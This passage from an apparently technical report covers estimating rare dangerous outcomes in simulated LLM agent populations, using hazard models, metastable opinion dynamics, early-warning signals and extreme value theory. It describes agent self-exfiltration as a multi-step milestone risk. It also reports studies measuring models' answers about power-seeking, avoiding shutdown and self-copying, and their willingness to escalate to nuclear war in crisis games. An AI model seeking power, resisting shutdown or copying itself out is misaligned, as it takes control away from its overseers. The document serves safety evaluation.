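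The way the runs ended also fits a constant hazard. Dividing up the whole pool instead of the sustainable half looks like a mistake that can happen in any round, regardless of what came before. The stock stayed level until the mistake, so tracking only the stock would have given no warning.

In the fishery, the hazard depended instead on how many rounds were left. It was close to zero for most of the game and rose sharply in the final rounds, so the number of safe rounds so far was of little use for predicting it.

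### How a known end date changes behaviour

Game theorists explain such endings by backward induction. In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody can punish a player for defecting, so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. Both players know this, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. People only partly follow this reasoning, and typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

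In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games that included ten-round dilemmas with an announced end.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Later rounds | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | Above 54% through round 9 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | Gradual decline | 56.9% |
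| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

If the limit is that cooperation must stay above half, Gemini 3 Pro meets it for nine rounds and then breaks it completely in the tenth. Data from the first nine rounds would support a very low estimate of the hazard of breaking the limit in round 10. That estimate might be fair if the model did not know round 10 was the last.

Agents in a group may also change their behaviour together. In ten-round games with three agents, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed towards the end and that the agents converged on similar uncooperative choices. Such a joint shift is especially dangerous when three greedy agents could exhaust a resource that would withstand one.

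An end date can also matter from the first round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a game with a fixed number of rounds to one that continued after each round with a stated probability. A 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, depending on the temperature, but its contributions barely fell in a known final round. The study suggests that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation but doesn't reason backwards from the end.

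In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. It was passive in the open-ended games, but when it faced defeat at a deadline it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a model's passivity in open-ended games would be poor evidence of how it would act in a crisis with a time limit.

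The simplest precaution is to give the agents the same information about when the simulation will end as they will have about any end date in deployment. If the real population has no end date, the researcher can stop each run at random, for example with probability 1/120 after every round. The expected number of remaining rounds is then always the same, so the agents have no final round to plan for. Random stopping also keeps censoring unrelated to the risk.

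### When partial progress survives a failed attempt

Some crossings require several steps. To copy itself to an outside server, for instance, an agent may need to obtain a password, rent a machine, transfer its files and start the program. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) shows that the risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases.

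Suppose a task has k milestones in a fixed order and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability p. The agent has a budget of B attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start (full reset), it needs k successes in a row. There are about B places where such a streak could begin, so for small p

P(completion) ≈ B × p^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed (full retention), the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, so

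P(completion) ≈ (Bp)^k / k!.

A checkpoint that saves progress partway gives a result in between. One example has four milestones, each with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and 100 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Chance of completion | Effect of doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 1 in 10 billion | 2 times the risk |
| Progress since a checkpoint after milestone 2 | 1 in 200 million | 4 times |
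| Only the attempt itself | 1 in 240,000 | 16 times |

This explains how the hazard shapes used earlier could arise. Under full reset, the cumulative risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so the hazard is constant. With full retention, the cumulative risk grows as the square of the number of attempts if there are two milestones, which is k = 2 in the yearly projection, and as the fourth power if there are four. Separate simulation runs don't carry over saved files, tools and memories, so twenty short runs are a poor test for a failure that a population assembles from them over months.

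Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini models tried to implement a research paper, a task with four milestones. The evaluators started each model from a prepared state at every milestone, ten times each, and all forty attempts failed. The method uses this record to calculate how many attempts would keep the chance of completing the task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

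If the chance of success p is at most 8.8% at every milestone, forty failures in a row have a probability of at least 2.5%. Under full reset, the chance of completion within B attempts is then at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185. Under full retention, the same bound on p keeps the chance of completion below 1% for only 10 attempts, because at p = 8.8% the chance of four successes in 11 attempts is above 1%.

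Both figures depend on the strong assumption that after every possible history, including anything the agent remembers, the next attempt at a milestone is no more likely to succeed than it was in the test. Measuring an average success rate is not enough to justify this assumption. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent knows a trick that makes every attempt succeed, and that in the rest every attempt fails. A test that starts afresh each time would measure a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. If attempts were independent, the agent would complete both milestones within two tries in 1 in 10,000 deployments, but the true figure is 1 in 100.

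The test doesn't check this assumption, and agents that learn from failure or share tips with one another would probably violate it. The prepared states may also differ from those that agents reach by themselves, and agents in the model can't skip a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues showing that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

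An operator can sometimes make the constant-hazard projection true by design. If the company wipes the population every 15 days and restarts it from a newly drawn starting condition, a year consists of 24.3 new runs. The 2.6% lower bound then requires no assumption about what happens after day 15. These resets reduce the risk when danger builds up with age, but increase it when most of the danger comes early, as in the example of the weak towns. Each reset must also erase everything that carries progress forward, including files, accounts and messages that the agents have left outside the simulation.

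## Populations that look settled and later change state

A population can behave the same way for weeks, with no trend in anything the researcher measures, then switch to a different way of behaving and stay there. Resetting the population every 15 days also lets an operator avoid this danger, which a projection over time can miss.

### Metastable, permanent or drifting

A metastable state is one that a population keeps for a long time but eventually leaves. Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011), in *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, start from a definition by the physicists Lebowitz and Penrose, in which a system in a metastable state has a single phase, is likely to take a long time to leave that state, and is unlikely to return once it has left. Their example is freezing fog, whose droplets stay liquid until they hit a tree or the ground, then freeze and don't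 melt until the weather changes.

A population can't leave a permanent state. In Emergence World, a town whose agents have all died stays dead, and an emptied GovSim pool never regrows. Slow drift differs from metastable and permanent states because it appears as a trend in the log. If the average of some quantity is higher in the second half of a run than in the first, and higher again in a run twice as long, the population has not settled. Neither a metastable state nor a permanent one produces such a trend, so a researcher can't tell them apart by looking for one.

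The task backlog eventually passes every limit, but it soon comes back down. By contrast, a population that leaves a metastable state usually stays in the new one, so a single change of state can put it over the limit for most of its remaining life.

### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) produced states that look settled and later change, using a simple population of 50 agents. The agents are all copies of one model, and each supports one of two opinions. At every step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, even of their own last answer, and the prompt gives them no reason to agree with anyone.

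In the main example, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" (A) and "biological sex classification" (B), with 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, the agents consistently moved to A. When 35 agents started on B, some runs ended near full agreement on A and others near full agreement on B. When 45 started on B, nearly every run ended on B.

Other cases had only one outcome. Gemma populations always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first. Llama 3.1 8B populations always moved to A on the gender question.

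De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to describe a population settling on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even split. The term applies regardless of which opinion is better, even to a choice between cats and dogs, because it compares the outcome only with the group's own usual preference.

### Conformity against bias

The team measured how likely an agent is to choose A at each balance m. For almost all models and opinion pairs, one formula fitted well:

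P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The conformity β sets how strongly agents follow the majority, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The model's bias h is positive toward A and negative toward B. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet whose atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pulls them in one direction.

A large population settles where the share of agents choosing A equals the share already holding it, which means m = tanh[β(m + h)]. This equation has two stable solutions, one on each side, if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

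|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The limit on the bias is 0.14 for a conformity of 1.5, 0.27 for 2 and 0.43 for 3. Below the limit, the population can get stuck on the side it doesn't prefer. Above it, that state doesn't exist, so the population always returns to the side it prefers.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 opinion pairs. The condition held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check these predictions, they simulated 20 random pairs per model ten times each, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula separated the pairs whose populations stayed on that side from those whose populations went back. Rewording the prompt's introduction kept the shape of the curve but could move a pair across the boundary, so these percentages apply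 only to the wording used.

### Temporary pressure with a lasting effect

The team also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn supporters of B among 50 ordinary Gemma agents moved the population to B, and it stayed there after they were removed. On the renewable energy question, with 225 stubborn agents, the population returned to its old opinion as soon as they were removed. In the first case, the ordinary agents had no memory, but each one still saw a majority for B and helped maintain it.

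When the number of stubborn agents was slowly raised and lowered, the same number produced opposite majorities depending on which side had been stronger earlier. A population can therefore look settled in a log because of something that happened before the log began.

The fitted curve also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to remove a state. For a conformity of 1.5 and no bias, the predicted number is about 9.8% of the number of ordinary agents, or five for 50 ordinary agents. Measured tipping points were close to the predictions on average across models and pairs.

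*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same kind of lock-in in Mistral agents, which kept a belief after the pressure to adopt it had ended, most clearly when the belief was an implausible claim they had at first resisted. But in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15. In one population of agents running a 3-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 90.7% to 16.7%. A small committed minority may therefore win over some populations but, as in this second study, only break up agreement in others.

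### Why persistence grows exponentially with group size

Under De Marzo and colleagues' own curve, the shifted state is permanent only in an infinitely large population, though they describe it as permanent. In a finite population, enough agents will eventually dissent at the same time by chance to tip the majority. The calculation below uses their curve with illustrative values, so its results do not come from their paper.

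Consider the next agent that changes its mind. The odds that it moves to A rather than to B are

r(m) = [(1 − m)/(1 + m)] × e^(2β(m + h)).

The first factor compares how many agents could move in each direction. The second is P(m) divided by 1 − P(m).

At β = 1.5 and h = 0, a large population settles at m = ±0.859, with about 93% of the agents on one side. In a population of 50, the next change is 1.5 times as likely to enlarge the majority as to shrink it when 40 agents are on A (m = 0.6), and 1.2 times as likely when 30 are. Losing the majority takes about 21 net moves, and the chance of that is roughly the product of the odds of shrinking at each level. A population of 100 needs twice as many moves against the same odds, so the product is squared.

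This is why the time to exit grows exponentially. For N agents, the product is e^(−N × barrier), where the barrier is half the area under ln r(m) between the tie and the settled state:

barrier = ½ × ∫ ln r(m) dm, from m = 0 to m = 0.859.

The integral is 0.230, so the barrier is 0.115 per agent. The mean time to switch sides, measured in rounds of N updates (one per agent on average), is then e^(0.115N) times a factor that hardly depends on N. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) states the theorem for a closely related update rule. For agents that respond to the balance among the others, the factor is about 20 rounds.

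| Agents | e^(0.115N) | Mean time to switch sides | Model calls needed | Chance of a switch in 20 runs of 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 60 rounds | 600 | Practically certain |
| 50 | 320 | 6,500 rounds | 330,000 | 45% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2 million rounds | 200 million | 0.2% |

With 10 agents, the population switches back and forth several times in most runs. A population of 100 agents following the same rule will almost certainly not switch in any of the twenty runs. A larger population can therefore look permanently settled in any run of practical length.

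This persistence is also reassuring if the deployed population is equally large, because an exit is just as unlikely there. Exits become a problem when the operator runs many copies, runs them for far longer, or splits the agents into smaller groups. Among a thousand populations of 50 agents, one would switch every six or seven rounds.

A bias makes one side more durable than the other. With h = 0.05 in favour of A, the barrier for leaving B falls to 0.058, and the barrier for leaving A rises to 0.186. For 50 agents, the exponential factor is then 18 for leaving B and about 11,000 for leaving A. The population fits the full definition by Lebowitz and Penrose only with a bias, because a population that has left B is then unlikely to return. Without a bias, it keeps switching between A and B forever.

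### What a steady record says about the exit

Measurements inside such a state are steady because the population settles quickly. At a conformity of 1.5, a small disturbance loses about 45% of its size each round. For the zero-bias case, *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) proves that a population kept on one side no longer depends on its starting point after about N × log N updates, while moving between the two sides takes time at least exponential in N. Bianchi and Gaudillière prove a similar separation of timescales when there is a bias.

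After settling, the population follows a quasi-stationary distribution, which is the long-run distribution given that no exit has happened yet. For 50 agents, the majority averages about 46, with a standard deviation of 2.7. One run of 200 rounds contains about as much information on this average as 60 independent readings, so it estimates the average to within one agent, but it most likely contains no exit.

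The size of the ordinary fluctuations is also little help in predicting ties. A tie is about eight standard deviations below the average, but the population is tied in about 15 of every 100,000 updates because the distribution has a much longer tail on that side than a bell curve does. A researcher who assumed a bell curve would expect to wait longer than the age of the universe for a tie.

Bianchi and Gaudillière prove that in large populations the wait for the exit follows an exponential distribution, so the hazard is nearly constant once the population has settled. This justifies the constant-hazard projection in this case. The projection still requires an estimate of the hazard, and 4,000 rounds without a switch show only that the mean wait is probably more than about 1,300 rounds. Changing the model, the prompt or the number of agents changes the barrier, so the old record no longer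 applies.

### How far to trust the fitted curve

A researcher can measure the curve with single calls to a model and then calculate an exit time too long for any simulation to reach. However, the exit time depends exponentially on the barrier, so it is very sensitive to errors. Lowering the conformity from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the barrier from 0.115 to 0.024. For 100 agents, this reduces the exponential factor in the exit time from about 100,000 to 11.

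The exit also depends on agents dissenting when nearly everyone agrees, and the fit has the least data for that situation. With a conformity of 3, the curve predicts that an agent facing a unanimous majority dissents 0.25% of the time. A researcher would need about 1,200 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The true rate could realistically be zero, in which case a unanimous population would never change. The memoryless agents in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) returned the most probable answer even when told to behave randomly, and a group of them could freeze in a poor arrangement. Some escaped when given a die as a source of randomness.

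The curve also changes with the number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues measured it for groups of 20 to 500 with three models, and found that conformity stayed the same or rose in larger groups, while the bias tended to shrink. Persistence may therefore grow even faster than the table shows.

Agents in real systems rarely observe all the others. Den Hollander and Jovanovski prove that the time before a population changes state still grows exponentially with its size when each pair of agents is linked only with a fixed probability. In their model, missing links weaken the majority's influence, which lowers the barrier to changing state. Agents with long-term memory or free conversation differ more from the model, and no comparable theorem covers them.

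*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) measured single agents and used the results to predict when a false consensus in a group would stop being stable. The first prediction, registered before any group ran, failed. A claim's wording turned out to also shift the point at which agents accept it. In a later test that accounted for this, the groups behaved as predicted in 15 of 16 cases.

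### Group size also decides which state comes first

In the examples so far, group size affects how long a population stays in a state. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that it also affects which state the population reaches. Their agents play a naming game in which two agents meet at each step, each picks one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and never sees the whole group.

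To study large groups with less compute, the team extracted each model's word probabilities for every possible memory and simulated agents that draw words from this table. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African", the more successful word, rose steadily with group size.

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
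| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as groups grow, and the models' tendencies then determine the outcome. The size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. In one case, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

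Exit times measured in small groups can be safely extrapolated to large ones only over a range of sizes where the preferred state doesn't change. Flint and colleagues' results mean that a group of 5 and a group of 500 may not favour the same state. Under the fitted curve with conformity 1.5, a switch takes about 600 calls with 10 agents, 4,000 with 20 and 19,000 with 30, so a researcher could observe many switches at these sizes. The logarithm of the exit time should rise along a nearly straight line as the group grows, as long as the preferred state stays the same.

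Even if a population always reaches the same state from a neutral start, another state may also be stable. For many of the word pairs, the team's equations for very large groups have two stable solutions. The population ends on the stronger word because agents with empty memories start on that side of the boundary, but agents who already agreed on the weaker word could stay with it. How long either agreement would last is unknown from the simulations, because each run stopped once the agents agreed or after 1,000 rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement varies with group size and levels off in large groups, according to Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*.

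### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Researchers in ecology and climate science have long looked for signs that a system is about to leave its current state. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its state becomes less stable. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely. Researchers usually track this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between consecutive measurements.

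Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for this in communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents choose a workplace each day, share its output, and can give each other resources, attack each other or raise new residents. An agent that runs out of resources dies. The team used prompts to suppress one human value at a time in half of the agents.

Zhang and colleagues used many runs to estimate how the number of residents tends to change at each population size. They found a high level that the community returns to, and a lower threshold below which it tends to collapse. The further apart these are, the more residents the community can lose and still recover.

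| Value suppressed | Distance to the collapse threshold | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The two measures rank the four conditions in the same order. The differences in autocorrelation look small but may matter. If a deviation shrinks by the same proportion each day, it halves in 46 days at an autocorrelation of 0.985 and in 99 days at 0.993. That assumption is rough, because without tradition the correlation fell below zero after eight to ten days, much faster than a steady decline from 0.958 would allow.

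The experiment compares kinds of community and doesn't forecast individual collapses. Zhang and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation from runs that stayed stable, so their results can't show whether it rises before a community collapses. They present the method as an empirical diagnostic rather than a proof.

Whether a warning is possible depends on why the population leaves its state. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms. In the first, conditions change until the state is no longer stable, for example because a model update gradually shifts the agents' bias. In the second, the state remains stable, but a rare run of chance events carries the population out of it. Slower recovery from disturbances is a sign of the first mechanism.

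The opinion populations show why it can miss the second. A disturbance fades by about 45% per round whether there are 50 agents or 100, so the autocorrelation from one round to the next is about 0.55 at both sizes. Yet the mean time to exit differs between them by a factor of about 300. In a population with constant conditions, the autocorrelation is no higher in the weeks before an exit than at any other time. The switch takes perhaps 15 rounds, too short a time to estimate an autocorrelation and act on it.

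Even when conditions change, the signal can be faint. Suppose the bias shifts from 0 to 0.05 against the current majority of 50 agents. The mean time to exit falls to less than a tenth of its earlier value, but the autocorrelation rises only from 0.55 to 0.60. With 200 rounds of data, the standard error is about 0.06, so the rise would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Chekroun and Lucarini find a similar mismatch in a standard model of a disappearing state. When the distance to the tipping point falls to a quarter, the recovery speed halves, but the barrier falls to an eighth.

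Tests in other fields support these doubts. In simulations of a system with constant random noise, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found no consistent warning before the system switched states. Warnings can also fail when the state is losing stability. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the common indicators can fail to signal a collapse in fairly simple ecological models, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that they may appear only very close to the tipping point. Random fluctuations may push the system into another state before then.

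Rising variance and autocorrelation can also give false alarms. Chekroun and Lucarini analysed a model from earlier research, with two interacting variables, that never loses stability. As they changed how strongly one variable amplifies the other, its variance rose about 980-fold and its autocorrelation reached 0.9997. In a comparison system whose recovery was slowing down, the variance rose less than ninefold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9981. Ranking the two systems by either indicator would have wrongly identified the first as the one at greater risk.

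Autocorrelation is therefore more useful for comparing designs, as Zhang and colleagues did, than for warning that a running population is about to change state. Starting some runs in another state is a better way to find out whether the population can settle there. De Marzo and colleagues needed only ten short simulations per opinion pair, each starting with 95% of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion, to see which populations would keep it.

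## Estimating rare extreme outcomes from the largest ones observed

Counting clean runs ignores how close each run came to the limit. If the limit on the task backlog is 20, a run that peaks at 19 and one that peaks at 5 both count as clean, but the first is a much stronger sign that some later run will cross the limit. Extreme value theory uses this information. A researcher records the peak of each run, fits a curve to the highest peaks, and uses the curve to estimate how often runs will reach levels that no run has reached.

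*Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of ways to generate artificial data on rare events, lists market crashes, extreme rainfall and infrastructure failures as events that such a curve can simulate. *TailBooster* (2026) notes that resampling past data generally can't do this because it doesn't produce values beyond the largest already seen.

### Threshold, scale and shape

Extreme value theory has two standard versions. One models the largest value in each block of observations, and the other models every value above a high threshold. It makes sense to combine them for agent populations. The researcher takes only the peak from each run, because high values within a run depend on one another, and then keeps only the peaks above a threshold.

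Theorems from the 1970s by Pickands and by Balkema and de Haan show that, under broad conditions, peaks above a high enough threshold nearly follow a single formula, the generalised Pareto distribution. For a peak that has passed the threshold u, the chance that it lies more than y above it is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

- The threshold u is the level above which the formula applies. If it is too low, the formula fits badly, and if it is too high, few peaks are left to fit.
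- The scale σ sets how far above the threshold the peaks typically lie. When ξ = 0, the average distance is exactly σ.
- The shape ξ sets how quickly higher peaks become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high peaks remain fairly likely. If ξ is negative, the curve has a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ|, and no peak can pass it.

### The level that one run in 10,000 passes

Suppose one run in ten passes the threshold, and a researcher wants the level that only one run in 10,000 passes. That is one in 1,000 of the runs above the threshold. Setting the formula equal to 1/1,000 and solving for y gives

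y = σ × (1,000^ξ − 1)/ξ, or σ × ln 1,000 when ξ = 0.

| Shape | Level passed by one run in 10,000, in scale units above the threshold | Ceiling of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 6.9 | None |
| 0.3 | 23 | None |

The task backlog illustrates these differences. In runs of 1,000 steps, about one run in ten reaches a backlog of 16. The chance of reaching a given level falls by a factor of 1.5 with each extra task, so the true shape is zero and the scale is 1/ln 1.5, or 2.47 tasks. The next table compares the true chances with those from curves that have the right threshold and scale but the wrong shape.

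| Backlog reached in a run | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 (true) | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 25 | 0.014% | 0.26% | 0.85% |
| 33 | Impossible | 0.01% | 0.24% |

The shape makes little difference to the estimated chance that the backlog reaches 20 tasks, just above the threshold. At 33 tasks, one curve gives a chance 24 times too high, and the curve with shape −0.2 gives no chance at all because it has a ceiling at about 28. A researcher who trusted that curve would conclude that the backlog never reaches 29, but the backlog eventually passes every limit. A negative shape estimate is therefore poor evidence of long-run boundedness, unless something in the system's rules explains the ceiling.

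### How many peaks it takes to know the shape

The usual estimate of the shape has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of peaks above the threshold. With 200 runs, n is about 20, and the standard error is 0.18 for a shape of −0.2, 0.22 for a shape of 0, and 0.29 for a shape of 0.3. If the estimate is 0, the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to 0.44, so the data are consistent with all three shapes. The table gives the resulting range for the one-in-10,000 level, assuming the scale is known.

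| Runs | Peaks above the threshold | Standard error of the shape | Range for the one-in-10,000 level, in scale units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.22 | 2.2 to 45 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.07 | 4.4 to 12 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 6.0 to 8.1 |

The range becomes narrow only at about 20,000 runs, and by then about two should have passed the level anyway. Extrapolating slightly above the highest peak is much safer than extrapolating a hundred times beyond the data.

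*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Zhou scored text from small language models for toxicity and fitted the formula to the worst 5% of scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, so nearly all of the earlier difference was due to chance. Zhou calculates that reliably comparing two groups whose shapes differ by 0.2 requires at least 393 values above the threshold in each group. If one run in ten exceeds the threshold, that would mean nearly 4,000 runs of each population.

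The scale of measurement can also distort the shape. Zhou's toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, and many of the worst are just below 1. On that scale the four models' tails looked very heavy, with shapes of about 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without end points, the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0. Any measure with a top value, such as an escalation ladder, can cause the same problem.

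### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A single model is much easier to study this way than a population because a researcher can test it on thousands of queries, and many of its failures are rare enough to require that many. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answered each request once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

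In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fitted a straight line to the test's ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high.

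For example, suppose 1% of queries score above −2 and 0.1% score above −1.5. The line then rises by 0.5 each time the share falls by a factor of ten, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.5. Scores of −2, −1.5 and −0.5 correspond to success probabilities of about 0.06%, 1.1% and 19%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore infer that 100,000 queries would probably include one that succeeds at least 19% of the time.

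Fitting a straight line assumes that the shape parameter is zero on this scale. Jones and colleagues then have to estimate only a slope and an intercept, which lets them use only ten values. They justify the assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by testing the forecasts.

The main test used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. On average, the forecast differed from the true value by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

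The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasting too high is the safer error, since a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

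The method also worked for a behaviour closer to agent misconduct. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has pushed that probability above 0.5, and in those cases the average error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

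In another experiment in the same study, the forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, especially the further they extrapolated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compared estimates with true probabilities and found a similar bias in another method, which overestimated most for the rarest events.

### One run in place of one query

To use this approach on a population, a researcher would replace each query with a whole run and each query's score with the run's peak. This would leave far less data because each run takes so many model calls. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a specific answer in one pass through the model, even if it was one in a million. At *SocioVerse2*'s rate, 1,000 runs of 15 steps would take 275 million model calls. With a more affordable 30 runs, the ten highest peaks would make up a third of the sample, which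 is too large a share to treat as the tail.

A peak also contains less information than an elicitation probability. The closest equivalent to that probability for a population is p(s), the chance of a crossing from starting condition s. A single pass can't compute p(s), so the researcher would have to estimate it by running each starting condition many times.

The forecast also differs in scope, because Jones and colleagues predict what happens with more queries of the same kind. The equivalent for 15-day runs is predicting the worst outcome among 10,000 other 15-day runs. That prediction applies to one population that runs for 400 years only if the hazard stays constant as the population ages.

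### No concessions in 21 nuclear crises

Extreme value theory is an obvious tool for studying escalation, because the outcomes that matter most are so rare. In Payne's crisis games, the escalation ladder includes eight options with negative values, from a symbolic concession (−5) to complete surrender (−95). Payne reports that no model chose any of them in 21 games and about 650 choices, even when it was losing. Models sometimes became less violent, but the mildest option any of them chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which has the value 0.

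None of the 21 games included a concession, so by the same calculation as for clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of games with one is 13%. Each model played in 13 games, so the bound for any one model is 21%. Both bounds apply only to crises like the seven in the tournament, and in several of those the players were told that backing down would be disastrous.

### When the simulator sets the tail

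Full nuclear war, the top rung of the ladder, occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, on turn 4 of a crisis in which each side believed the other was about to strike first. The other two were the accidents described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action.

Payne included these accidents to represent miscommunication and technical failure. Whenever a player chooses an action of 125 or above, the simulator raises it by one to three rungs with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The top four rungs are 725, 850, 950 and 1,000, so an accident can turn any choice from 725 upwards into full nuclear war.

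This makes Claude's record of no full wars less reassuring. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude went to exactly 850, a threat to destroy cities. Suppose Claude chose that rung each time, that accidents of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, and that the ladder stops at 1,000. Each choice would then have had a 3% to 10% chance of ending in full war, and ten such choices would have had a 29% to 65% chance of producing at least one.

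GPT-5.2's two full wars would disappear from the data without the accident rule, and there would probably have been more if the rule had raised actions by up to five rungs. A curve fitted to these peaks would therefore partly reflect the accident probability that Payne chose. That may be acceptable if real accidents happen at about the same rate, but running more games can't show whether they do. A researcher should at least fit the models' choices and the final outcomes separately.

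Payne chose the ladder's numbers, and the models saw only verbal descriptions, so the distance from 850 to 1,000 has no natural meaning. Different spacing would give a different estimated tail shape. The ladder also ends at 1,000, so there is nothing higher to extrapolate to. It is simpler to count how often the models choose the top rung and calculate a bound on its probability.

### Sudden spikes in earlier simulations

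*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that escalation can be sudden. Each run simulated eight nations for 14 days, with the same model controlling all eight. The study tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs for each combination. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than 50% in a single turn, most often with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

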